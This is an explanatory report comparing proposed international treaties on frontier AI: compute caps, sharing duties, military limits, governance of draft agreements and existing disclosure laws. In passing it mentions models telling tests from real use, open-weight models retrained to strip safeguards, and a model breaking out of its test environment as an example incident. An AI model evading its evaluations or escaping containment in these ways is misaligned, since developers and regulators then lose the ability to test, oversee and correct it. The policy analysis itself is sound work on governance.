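# An international charter for advanced AI: duties to share progress and limits on military use

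## What would an international charter on advanced AI require?

An international charter on advanced AI is a proposed treaty under which governments would accept binding rules about frontier AI. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, whether or not their developers have released them. No such treaty is in force in December 2026. "Charter" here means any such proposal that includes a sharing duty, a military limit or both. A sharing duty is a legal obligation to disclose or hand over part of one's AI progress to named recipients. A military limit is a legal restriction on developing, supplying or using AI for armed forces.

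The promises a government can usefully make depend on how advanced AI models are built, because some of the inputs are easy to control and others can hardly be controlled.

### Making a frontier model

A developer starts with a neural network, a large web of simple processing units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. The developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, and whenever the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that it does slightly better. This first stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by more than 100 independent experts. In a second stage, which needs less computing power and more human labour, the developer trains the model further on selected examples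 and rewards it for good answers. Building a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the result is a file of numbers. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model and alter it.

Computing power is the easiest ingredient of AI to govern, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains why. Chips are physical objects, so two groups cannot use the same chip at once, and the owner can cut off a user by disconnecting it. Chips can also be counted, and the amount of calculation used to train a model, called training compute, can be measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required developers to report any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. Large training sites are hard to hide because they draw up to dozens of megawatts and can cover several football fields. A small number of firms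 also dominate the key steps in making advanced chips, which makes export controls more practical.

Data and algorithms have none of these properties. Once someone has published a method, copying it costs almost nothing, and the copies remain even if the original is withdrawn. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Patents, contracts and criminal law slow copying, but less effectively across borders.

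A developer can keep a model's weights secure while letting customers use the model over the internet, and many do. Once weights are leaked or deliberately released, though, they are as easy to copy as any other file. Models whose weights anyone may download are called open-weight models. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* credits them with broadening access and enabling research, but warns that nobody can contain them after release and that others can then retrain them to get round their safeguards. In November 2025, the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed models, according to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

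Developers can copy some of a model's capabilities even when its weights are well guarded. In a technique called distillation, they train a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher", and some have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation cannot directly advance the frontier because it needs a teacher, but it lets followers catch up cheaply.

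Control over chips also has gaps. A state could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, although as of 2024 nobody had shown this for an AI supercomputer. Developers may learn to spread training across many small sites. Finding a data centre also does not reveal what its owner is running there. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. Counting chips is therefore most useful for monitoring the frontier, where developers keep spending more, and becomes less useful over time for tracking any given dangerous ability.

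Some treaty clauses are much more practical than others because inspectors can check compliance more easily. If a charter required large training runs to be reported, inspectors could compare the reports with chips, buildings and power bills. They would have very little evidence to examine when enforcing a ban on passing an algorithm to a neighbour.

### Treaties and political commitments

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, "whatever its particular designation". A charter, accord or convention can therefore be a treaty, and its title does not settle whether it is binding. A treaty in force binds its parties, which must perform it in good faith and cannot use their domestic law to justify breaking it.

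Many treaties require a state to ratify them after signing, which confirms its consent. Until then, a signatory has only to avoid defeating the treaty's purpose. A state may also attach a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes the effect of a clause for itself, unless the treaty forbids this or the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's purpose. This matters for a charter with two duties because, if the drafters did not forbid reservations, a government could accept everyone else's disclosures while exempting its own armed forces. The other parties would then have to argue about whether the exemption was compatible with the charter's purpose.

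The Vienna Convention covers agreements between states, but companies build most frontier models. A charter would have to reach those companies indirectly, by obliging their governments to make and enforce laws. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), a proposal from the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, suggests obligations of this kind, under which no state would allow unacceptably dangerous AI within its "sphere of effective control".

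A political commitment is a public promise between states that creates no legal obligation. The United States said in a submission to the International Law Commission, the UN body that works on the development of international law, that its diplomats reserve words such as "shall" and "agree", and any clause on "entry into force", for texts with legal effect. States can make political commitments quickly and flexibly, and the US president can do so without approval from Congress. A government that ignores one may still damage its reputation. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* notes that such commitments can create moral and political incentives to comply, and that they are used as forerunners of binding agreements. Much AI diplomacy has taken this form. In the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, for example, 28 countries and the European Union affirmed the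 need to develop AI safely.

### Arms control and non-proliferation

The debate about AI draws on two older ideas about controlling weapons, arms control and non-proliferation, which people often confuse. Here, arms control means limits among those who already have a weapon, and non-proliferation means stopping others from getting it. The teaching unit *Theoretical foundations* makes roughly the same distinction and associates arms control with restrictions on the number and quality of existing arms. NATO's *Arms control, disarmament and non-proliferation*, updated in April 2026, uses "arms control" more broadly, for almost any agreed restraint on weapons, including restraint on their spread. It also includes agreements that make military forces more transparent, because these lower the risk that one side misreads the other.

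New START, which expired in February 2026, was an arms control agreement under which the United States and Russia accepted inspections and obligations about their own arsenals. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, is mostly about preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. States that had not detonated a nuclear device before 1967 agree not to pursue one when they join, while every state keeps a right to peaceful nuclear energy, according to NTI's glossary page *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. The treaty also commits its parties to the goal of nuclear disarmament. It therefore already combines restraint with a kind of sharing, although the sharing covers civilian technology and excludes weapons.

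A mutual promise by the United States and China to keep frontier models out of certain weapons would be arms control, while American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China are closer to non-proliferation. A duty to share progress suits arms control, which works better when each side can see what the other is doing, but fits badly with non-proliferation, which generally depends on keeping knowledge in few hands. Much of the disagreement about a charter is about which of these two problems AI most resembles, and it may well resemble both.

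### What the duties are for

One of the three worries behind proposals for a charter is accident, particularly loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. In February 2026, the report concluded that existing systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously, and that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Competition makes the problem worse because a developer that fears losing a race has reason to skip safety work. Ho and colleagues observe that people already use national competitiveness as an argument against regulation.

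Another fear is that if one company or government gained a large lead in a technology that speeds up science, industry and war, others might never be able to check its power. Cass-Beggs and colleagues object that a small, unrepresentative group in high-income countries already makes decisions that could affect everyone, and they list the concentration of power as a possible subject for a separate agreement.

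The remaining aim is to prevent war. *Theoretical foundations* recounts the economist Thomas Schelling's argument that a government that thinks war is close will be tempted to launch a surprise attack if striking first brings an advantage. He concluded that the main job of arms control is to weaken that temptation. Similarly, a government that believed its rival was about to gain an irreversible lead in AI would have a motive to act early, by sabotage or by force, even if the rival had no aggressive plans.

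These aims can conflict. Accidents are probably easier to prevent when few organisations build dangerous systems, and Cass-Beggs and colleagues would confine one tier of risky AI to a single international laboratory to stop companies and countries from racing to build it and cutting corners. But people who mainly fear dominance will scrutinise who runs that laboratory.

### One treaty for both duties?

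Governments hide technical progress partly because a rival could turn it into weapons or infer from it what weapons to expect. The case for combining a duty to share progress with limits on military use is that disclosure would be less risky if every party had credibly given up some military uses of AI, though it is hard to say how much less. Companies also keep secrets to protect their products, which military limits would not change. Military risk may be a government's main reason for secrecy but only a minor one for a company.

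Openness would in turn support the limit on military use. Satellites can spot a warship, but a model trained for targeting can run in the same kind of building, on the same chips, as a model that answers customer complaints. Outsiders know little about how developers build their most advanced models, and least about the unreleased systems that companies use internally. If parties had to disclose their large training runs and what the resulting models can do, a secret military programme would need undeclared chips, power and staff. A state might still manage this, but it would have to deceive its partners continuously, and each accurate declaration would leave it less room to hide the programme.

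There is also a bargaining argument for sharing. A state that is behind in AI has little reason to accept limits that freeze its position unless it gets something in return. Ho and colleagues suggest that access to frontier AI and its benefits could induce states to join, though they call the idea speculative. Similar thinking lay behind the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control.

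But sharing progress can arm every recipient, because AI is dual-use, meaning the same system can serve civilian purposes and military or harmful ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Defenders need this information to repair the software, but attackers can use it to break in. Ho and colleagues treat dual-use as a central obstacle to their own idea of a body that would spread access to frontier AI. Sharing the means of building such a system makes the obstacle larger, because the recipient can then remove the original developer's restrictions.

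The conflict is sharper because a state can abandon a military promise but cannot give back an algorithm it has learned or weights it has copied. The United States left the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles in 2019 after years of accusing Russia of violating it, and Russia has since withdrawn from the treaties on open skies and on conventional forces in Europe, as NATO records. A party that left a charter in the same way would keep everything it had received. This seems a stronger objection than the general point about dual use, because it would hold even if every party had joined in good faith.

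The military risk of sharing depends on what a party shares. Telling a rival that a training run took place, how large it was and which safety tests the model failed gives away little that would help it build a weapon, whereas handing over the weights gives away nearly everything. A charter could therefore combine a military limit with a narrow sharing duty at modest risk, but a narrower duty does less for countries that fear dominance, because they would learn about the leader's model without getting one themselves.

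Negotiators have a more practical reason to keep the duties separate. Each duty gives some governments grounds to refuse, so a single treaty containing all of them would face every objection at once. Cass-Beggs and colleagues avoid this problem by proposing a framework convention, a treaty that sets shared aims and procedures and leaves the hard commitments to later protocols, which states negotiate and sign one at a time. They list separate possible protocols on wide access to AI tools, the sharing of benefits and the risks of military use, but they work out only a public safety protocol in any detail.

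Current proposals rarely contain both duties in full. The one binding text among these examples, the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI and human rights (2024), excludes national defence from its scope. It says the parties "shall, as appropriate" exchange relevant and useful information about AI's significant effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, including risks that arise in research. The word "shall" makes this a legal obligation, but "as appropriate" leaves each government considerable room to decide what it covers.

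## Which proposals exist, and what does each ask for?

Researchers and campaigners have been publishing treaty drafts for advanced AI since 2023. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of the field, cites many of them, including a campaign group's plan for a pause and a civilian-only scheme for certifying national jurisdictions.

Six drafts show the range of proposals. They differ mainly over whether anyone should keep building more capable models, and their rules on sharing mostly follow from their position on that. Two would stop development, two would move it to a single international project, one would let companies continue slowly and in public, and one would leave the hard rules to later negotiations.

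### Stopping development

The most detailed text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California. Its staff expect superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work, to end in catastrophe if anyone builds it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen draft articles with a commentary on each. Scher and colleagues published a conference version in July 2026.

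Article I contains the main promise. Each party "does not develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence", and must prevent anyone in its jurisdiction from doing so. Nobody knows how much further progress would produce such a system, so the article also bans work that would "materially advance" towards one. Article II defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. An inspector could hardly test for that, so under the same article anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence.

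Article IV sets those limits in training compute:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, all training is illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must first report the run, including all its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Below 10²² FLOP, developers need no permission.

A separate cap of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of existing models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times as much compute as the main cap allows, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already exceeded that cap by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not substantially retrain them.

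The treaty mainly controls hardware, which MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language guide to the text, treats as easier to control than software. Article V gives parties 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. This threshold fits the treaty's training limits. A cluster of that size needs about a week to reach 10²² FLOP but two years to reach 10²⁴, so someone with undeclared chips could do little more than small experiments. Article VI requires monitoring of chip factories and presumes against sales to countries outside the treaty, and Article VII has inspectors check how the declared chips are used.

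Article VIII is the clause most at odds with a duty to share progress. It restricts research into making general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, training it outside monitored sites, and improving AI chips. An international technical body sorts this work into controlled research, which it monitors, and prohibited research, which parties must not "assist, encourage, or share". The article explicitly counts teaching and publishing prohibited research as violations. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, stays legal.

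Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They propose restrictions anyway because better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability about threefold each year, close to the rate Ho and colleagues cite. A cap on computing alone would therefore allow more capable models every year, and the authorities would have to monitor ever smaller clusters, eventually including home computers.

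Article III gives decision-making power to an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. The council acts by consensus, and either member can veto the technical body's decisions. Article XIV lets the council amend the whole treaty, also by consensus. Other parties may send it recommendations, which it need not adopt. A country that joined would therefore accept rules that two foreign governments could later rewrite without its agreement. Scher and colleagues argue that the arrangement reflects who leads in AI and keeps the rules flexible, and they allow for the council to grow. It would still be hard to persuade countries such as India or France to accept it.

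The remaining articles deal mostly with information and disputes. Article IX requires each party to set up an agency to enforce the research rules at home. Article X protects whistleblowers, provides for inspections of suspected sites, and requires the technical body to pass everything it learns to the United States and China. Article XI gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. Article XIII allows the technical body to test new models but bars parties from models they did not train unless the owner agrees. That bar is hard to reconcile with Articles IV and X, under which the technical body can request a copy of any monitored model and must give both countries all the information it receives. Negotiators would have to decide which rule takes precedence. Article XV makes the treaty permanent but lets a party leave after a year's notice.

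Article XII lets a party take "Protective Actions" if it has credible evidence that any state or group is working towards superintelligence in breach of the rules. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, the party must first try milder measures, such as sanctions. It must also publish its purpose, its targets and its conditions for stopping, and the Executive Council reviews the action. The other parties promise not to treat a proportionate action as a provocation. The article also applies to non-parties, so a country that never accepted the rules could be attacked for breaking them.

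No article of the proposed treaty limits military use as such. An army could run any existing model for any purpose, including targeting, and Article VII allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites. The closest provision is in an appendix on steps toward the treaty, where Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China begin with a joint declaration renouncing the first use of AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids, hospitals and election systems.

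*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), a shorter draft from two years earlier, proposed the same ceiling. It would have each state prohibit "the civilian or military development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP. It would also ban human-level AI and superintelligence for civilian or military purposes, however little computing they need. Because the cap covers possession and use, it would seem to outlaw many models that companies already sell, which MIRI's text avoids. Anyone who builds or uses a system between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show that they follow safety rules. Below 10²¹ FLOP, the treaty leaves regulation to each state. It sets no special rules for weapons.

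Miotti's treaty does contain a sharing duty, and it covers information about risk:

- Article IV commits states to share information "in good faith" about the monitoring of AI capabilities and development.
- Article V has them report how many advanced chips they hold in large concentrations, and where.
- Article VIII sets up a hotline between leaders and requires states to report evidence of dangerous development, suspected violations and "insights about dangerous capabilities". States must place the same duty on civilian developers.

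The last of these could be hard to apply. Explaining how a model became dangerous may also show others how to make one, and the article does not specify how much detail developers should give.

The clauses on benefits and on the arms race are much weaker, since they only commit states to keep talking. Under Article VII, states agree to collaborate on "effective measures" to distribute the benefits of safe AI globally, but the article sets no amounts, recipients or deadlines. Article IX commits them to negotiate an end to any AI arms race. A yearly conference in Geneva would review the computing limits until the parties had created an agency to adjust them. That agency could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build superintelligence safely. The treaty has no voting rule for the conference or the agency.

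### One project for everyone

A ban leaves open who, if anyone, should do the research needed to lift it safely. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose giving that research to a single institution. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a contested term for AI that roughly matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. MAGIC would be the only body allowed to train models above a set compute threshold, for which the paper again suggests 10²⁴ FLOP. Member states would order cloud-computing companies to block larger runs by anyone else, and would deny advanced chips to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. *Taking control* (2023), a companion paper by Miotti and Akash Wasil, presents the consortium and the compute cap as one package, because the cap would let MAGIC work without having to race anyone.

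The consortium would be nearly as secretive as a weapons laboratory. Scientists would work in separate compartments, undergo background checks and monitoring of their private lives, and sign non-disclosure agreements, with prison as a possible penalty for breaking them. They could not move to similar projects afterwards. Hausenloy and colleagues would have the consortium vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member states, because a safety method can also add capability. For example, if the consortium found a way to get the same performance from a smaller, more controllable model, someone else could apply the method to the largest model available and get a far stronger one.

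Members would instead receive what the research produces. Hausenloy and colleagues expect this to be scientific results first, perhaps medical ones, which cost almost nothing to pass on, and later a share of the profits from more general systems. They describe the arrangement as a compromise, with broad participation in the moratorium and narrow participation in the most advanced research. This is benefit sharing, which means giving others the gains from AI without the means to build it. The paper leaves political feasibility aside and includes no rule on military use and no voting system. These omissions are a serious gap, since an institution with a monopoly on the most powerful AI would need a very good answer to the question of who commands it.

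Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has drafted a treaty for a body with the working name "Intelsat for AGI" in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The paper defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. Nine founding states would run the project: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four matter because of their place in the chip supply chain. Other countries, including China, could pay to join later.

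The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI and eventually superintelligence, with training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Members could train models above 10²⁷ FLOP only with the project's approval and under oversight to check that the models were not becoming able to automate AI research. That threshold is a thousand times the ceiling in the other three texts, so a lot of commercial development could continue outside the project.

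Votes would be proportional to equity. The United States would hold 52%, the other eight founders 15% between them, and all countries in good standing 10%. Later investors could buy the remaining 23% in stages, but companies and individuals would get no votes with their shares. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the vote. These include which company does the work, what constraints the AI must respect, when to deploy a model and when to release its weights.

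If every share voted, the nine founders together would have 67% of the vote, just enough to take major decisions. But if companies bought the whole 23% and those shares weren't counted, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5%, and could take major decisions alone. Forethought's outline prevents this by also requiring the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). The draft treaty text omits that condition, and anyone who took up the draft would need to restore it.

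Two physical safeguards would back up the votes. Half of the project's computing power would sit outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding state would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. If engineers could make it work, the project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. Forethought says it fears that the United States might seize the whole project once it had AGI.

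Countries outside the project could still benefit if they were in good standing, meaning they had neither trained models above the threshold without permission nor attacked members. They would receive a share of the profits, paid access to the models the project chose to open up, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. States not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade. The sovereignty promise is the closest thing to a military limit in the text, though it leaves a great deal of military activity unrestricted. The plan's aims also include a preference for avoiding "destructive or destabilising applications".

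### The real Intelsat

This scheme is modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that set up the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that the United States had a large technical lead in the early 1960s and could have built the network by itself. It chose an international body because it wanted to win influence in developing countries during the Cold War and avoid a private monopoly by the telephone company AT&T.

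The founding states signed interim agreements in 1964. Votes depended on expected use of the system, which gave the United States 60.1%, and the rules kept its share from falling below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% on top of the American vote, so some European countries had to agree. On a few subjects, such as budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days of deadlock. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously. The first satellite was launched in 1965, and the network reached every inhabited region in time to broadcast the moon landing in 1969.

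American dominance was temporary by design. Permanent agreements took effect in 1973 and capped the American vote at 40%, and the American company that had managed the system gave up that role by 1979. Forethought copies this feature by proposing an interim treaty, with permanent terms due five years after AGI arrives or in 2045, whichever comes first. The comparison seems weakest here. In 1973 the United States lost some influence over telephone traffic, a loss it could accept. A government that had controlled AGI for five years would enter the renegotiation far stronger than any other state, and might see no reason to give anything up.

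Forethought also leaves out the part of Intelsat that most resembles a sharing duty, which is members' free access to "all inventions, technical data and information". In the AGI version, the project owns the intellectual property, and members receive profits, votes and the right to buy advanced chips. The omission is understandable, since a satellite design is less dangerous in the wrong hands than AGI technology. Intelsat also did not have to settle military use internally, because armed forces built separate satellite systems. An AGI project that claimed a monopoly on the technology could not count on armed forces building their own.

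Forethought presents all this work as unfinished and says in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) that it does not plan to take the research further for now.

### Slowing down in public

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for a scenario called AI 2027, released *AI 2040*, a very different scenario in which the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it "Plan A" because it is a recommendation, not a prediction. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes it as essentially an arms control deal, in which the two countries regulate frontier AI jointly so that neither has to fear that the other will cut corners.

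The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the scenario, sets out the openness the deal requires. It says any version of the deal must let each government see how the other uses its computing power, protect model weights from theft by states, and keep frontier AI available to consumers. The plan compares four ways to meet these conditions and recommends the most open one, "total research transparency". Under this rule, frontier projects would publish almost all their algorithms, code and documentation as soon as they produced them.

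Research would take place in special data centres. Companies would still own the machines, but auditors and monitoring devices from both governments would make sure every activity left a record. One database would hold the weights, some of the training data and a few other sensitive items, and no human could look inside it directly. A second would hold everything else, including the code and the AI systems' written reasoning. Anyone could request material from it, and whatever left the building would also go into a free public archive.

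Limiting all outgoing data to about one megabyte per second would protect the weights. At that speed, a one-terabyte file would take nearly twelve days to send, even if it used the whole connection, and every byte would go into the public archive on the way out. Members of the public could buy computing time inside the centres and run experiments on unfinished models, with the same access as a company's own researchers.

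The three alternatives are more closed. Under "filtered transparency", auditors inside a secure boundary would publish reports with sensitive parts removed. Under "algorithmic security", researchers could not leave the site or send messages out. The third would ban large-scale AI research altogether, as MIRI's treaty largely would. The group very roughly estimates that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under its preferred rule, 47% under the filtered version and 14% under the strictest one. It accepts the higher figure because it worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects.

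The two governments would decide which capabilities are too dangerous to build, which algorithms to allow and how quickly to proceed. The transparency rules divide uses of AI into tiers by danger. AI systems that do AI research could run only inside the research centres. Those that work in hazardous areas, such as building robots or studying engineered pandemics, would have to leave logs, and most everyday uses could stay private. The tiers are defined by the AI's task, with no mention of the user, so an army's system would presumably fall into the tier for its task.

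### Leaving the hard rules for later

The framework convention that Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose requires the least of states at the start, because a government could join it without signing any of the later protocols. Even the single international laboratory for risky work, the part that most resembles MAGIC, would bind only the states that chose to accept it. The convention by itself therefore settles almost nothing about sharing progress or limiting military use, and a government could remain a member for years without doing either.

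### Where the drafts divide over sharing

These proposals differ most in how they treat new algorithms. Suppose a researcher finds a way to train a general-purpose model with a tenth of the usual computing power. Publishing or teaching the method would probably violate MIRI's treaty. A researcher at MAGIC could go to prison for disclosing it. Forethought's project would own it. Under Plan A, it would appear in a public archive almost immediately.

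The drafts differ much less on model weights. Where they allow powerful new models, they require the weights to be kept secure, and none requires a leading country to give a finished frontier model to its rivals.

MIRI's treaty text requires disclosure while forbidding the spread of research. Developers must open their code and data to inspectors, but the information goes only to an international body and two governments, so a university in a third country would learn nothing from it. Plan A sends similar information to everyone. Either arrangement could reassure a government about its rivals, but only Plan A could help it catch up with them.

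This difference stems from a disagreement about facts. MIRI thinks that states can hold back dangerous research, partly because few people can do it: perhaps 5,000 researchers work at the top AI companies, and a few hundred of them may be critical. The AI Futures Project thinks that protecting algorithms from a determined state is extraordinarily difficult, because a researcher can memorise an idea and leave with it. Yet both want new algorithms to arrive more slowly, which the AI Futures Project calls its main defence against leaks. Their disagreement over secrecy and openness is therefore mostly about what to do with the discoveries that people make anyway.

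Military limits get far less attention in these texts than limits on development, as the comparison shows.

| Proposal | Who must do what | What parties share | Military use | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's agreement: Scher and colleagues | States ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, restrict research and declare large chip clusters | Code, data and chip records go to inspectors; sharing prohibited research is illegal | No ban on use; military force permitted against violators as a last resort | United States and China, by consensus |
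| Compute-cap treaty: Miotti | States ban systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those above 10²¹ | Risk information and chip locations; a promise to work on sharing benefits | The ban covers armies; a promise to negotiate against an arms race | Yearly conference, later an agency; no voting rule |
| MAGIC: Hausenloy and colleagues | States block large training runs outside one international developer | Vetted results and profits; research stays secret | No rule | The consortium; no voting rule |
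| Intelsat for AGI: Forethought | Members need approval to train above 10²⁷ FLOP; the project builds AGI | Profits and paid access; weights divided among founders | A promise not to use AI against other states' sovereignty | Votes by equity, with 52% for the United States |
| Plan A: AI Futures Project | United States and China slow development and regulate it jointly | Nearly all algorithms and code, with everyone; weights stay secret | Transparency tiers depend on the danger of the task, whoever the user is | The American and Chinese governments |
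| Framework convention: Cass-Beggs and colleagues | States accept common aims, then choose protocols | Left to possible protocols on access and benefits | Left to a possible protocol | The states that negotiate each protocol |

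## What would have to be shared, with whom, and when?

A duty to "share substantial progress" is too vague for a treaty. One government might think it had complied by sending a press release, while another accused it of a breach for withholding a single training technique. Drafters would have to specify what a developer must share, who receives it and which event starts the time limit for sharing it.

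### Six things a developer could share

Capability test results describe what a model can do, such as how often it finds flaws in software. A regulator can use them to decide whether the model needs tighter security. A rival can use them to see what is possible and where to invest, but learns little about how to achieve the same results. Disclosure can't be undone, though most results lose their value once a better model arrives.

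An incident report describes a failure, such as a model breaking out of its test environment, so that other developers can check whether they have the same weakness. Attackers can also use the report to find that weakness, so sending it to the wrong people does irreversible harm. The danger usually ends once the affected parties fix the flaw.

Safety methods are techniques for making models behave as intended or for catching them when they do not. Sharing them cannot be undone, but there is rarely a reason to regret it, because everyone benefits when a rival's models are safer. However, a detailed description of a filter helps people get round it, and Hausenloy and colleagues warn that some safety methods also make models more capable.

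Algorithmic advances are closest to what most people would call progress. With a better training method, a recipient who has enough chips can build a stronger model, or build the same model for less money. The recipient keeps that ability whatever happens to the treaty.

Developers can also keep a model's weights and let others use or test the model under conditions, which is called structured access. This is the easiest form of sharing to stop, because the developer can close the account. The user still keeps every answer the model gave, and with enough answers could train a cheaper imitation by distillation.

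Handing over the weights gives up that control for good, as with open-weight models.

Much of the disagreement about a duty to share comes from treating these six things as one. Others can learn about progress from test results and incident reports, but sharing algorithms and weights gives them the progress itself.

### Who receives it

Companies would probably be most willing to report to a national regulator, since it can demand answers, keep them confidential and act on them. But information that stops there doesn't help other countries. An international body could compare reports from several countries and warn all of them, but no existing body can demand such reports from frontier developers, and its staff would come from competing states. MIRI's draft shows the risk for smaller countries, since its technical body must pass what it learns to only two governments.

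Rival developers can act fastest on news of a shared flaw because they run similar systems. They could also gain the most commercially from the rest of a report, and competition law limits what companies may tell each other about their plans.

Public disclosure gives information to hostile governments and criminals, but also to the outside experts who may be best placed to interpret it. Arnold and Llerena (2026) observe in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that after a serious AI security breach in July 2026, outside experts analysed the known facts in blogs and posts and asked many of the most useful questions.

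### The duties that already exist

Several laws already require some of this sharing. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, only China and the European Union required incident reporting for general-purpose AI. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* reports that Illinois was the first of the three to require outside audits.

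The EU has the most demanding rules. Its AI Act places special duties on companies whose models pose "systemic risk", and a voluntary code of practice describes one way to meet those duties. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which is part of the code, a developer gives the EU's AI Office a report on each such model by the time the model goes on the market. The report contains all test results relevant to systemic risk, a description of how the developer ran the tests, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The developer usually updates the report every six months for its most capable models.

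The same chapter nearly creates a duty to share algorithmic progress. The report must explain any material change in the risks. Examples include new architectures that make models much more efficient and newly found scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it. The report also outlines the techniques the developer plans to use over the next six months, and a separate document estimates when the developer will reach the next level of dangerous capability. Independent evaluators get free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed. Of the six things, only the weights are largely absent, because the developer may give evaluators access in another way.

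*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires much less. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a model, summaries of their risk assessments. Every three months they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. New York's RAISE Act contains similar duties but takes effect only on 1 January 2027. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will run it, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The insurance publisher IRMI lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

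Companies also exchange information voluntarily through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members, which by then included Amazon and Meta, had agreed to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Members can leave, and no law requires them to share the same information with a government.

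| Scheme | Deadlines | Who receives the information | Does it cross borders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Model report by market release; incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The AI Office, and national authorities for some incidents | Only to foreign regulators that have a confidentiality agreement |
| California's SB 53 | Incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent; internal-use summaries every three months | The Office of Emergency Services; the public sees frameworks and release reports | Incident reports may go to the US federal government; no provision for foreign ones |
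| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent; internal-use summaries every three months | The new state office | May go to "other governmental entities" at the office's discretion |
| Frontier Model Forum | None set by law | Member companies | Only among members, all of them American in March 2025 |

Very little of this confidential information can reach other countries, which reliably receive only what the companies publish. *Article 78*, the confidentiality clause of the European Union's AI Act, allows but does not require the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU, and only "where necessary" and under an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. A developer may also black out parts of its European report if national security laws that apply to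 it require it, so the US government could in principle stop an American company from telling the EU about the most sensitive advances.

The American duties may not last either. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September 2026 on a bill that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models.

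### What should start the clock?

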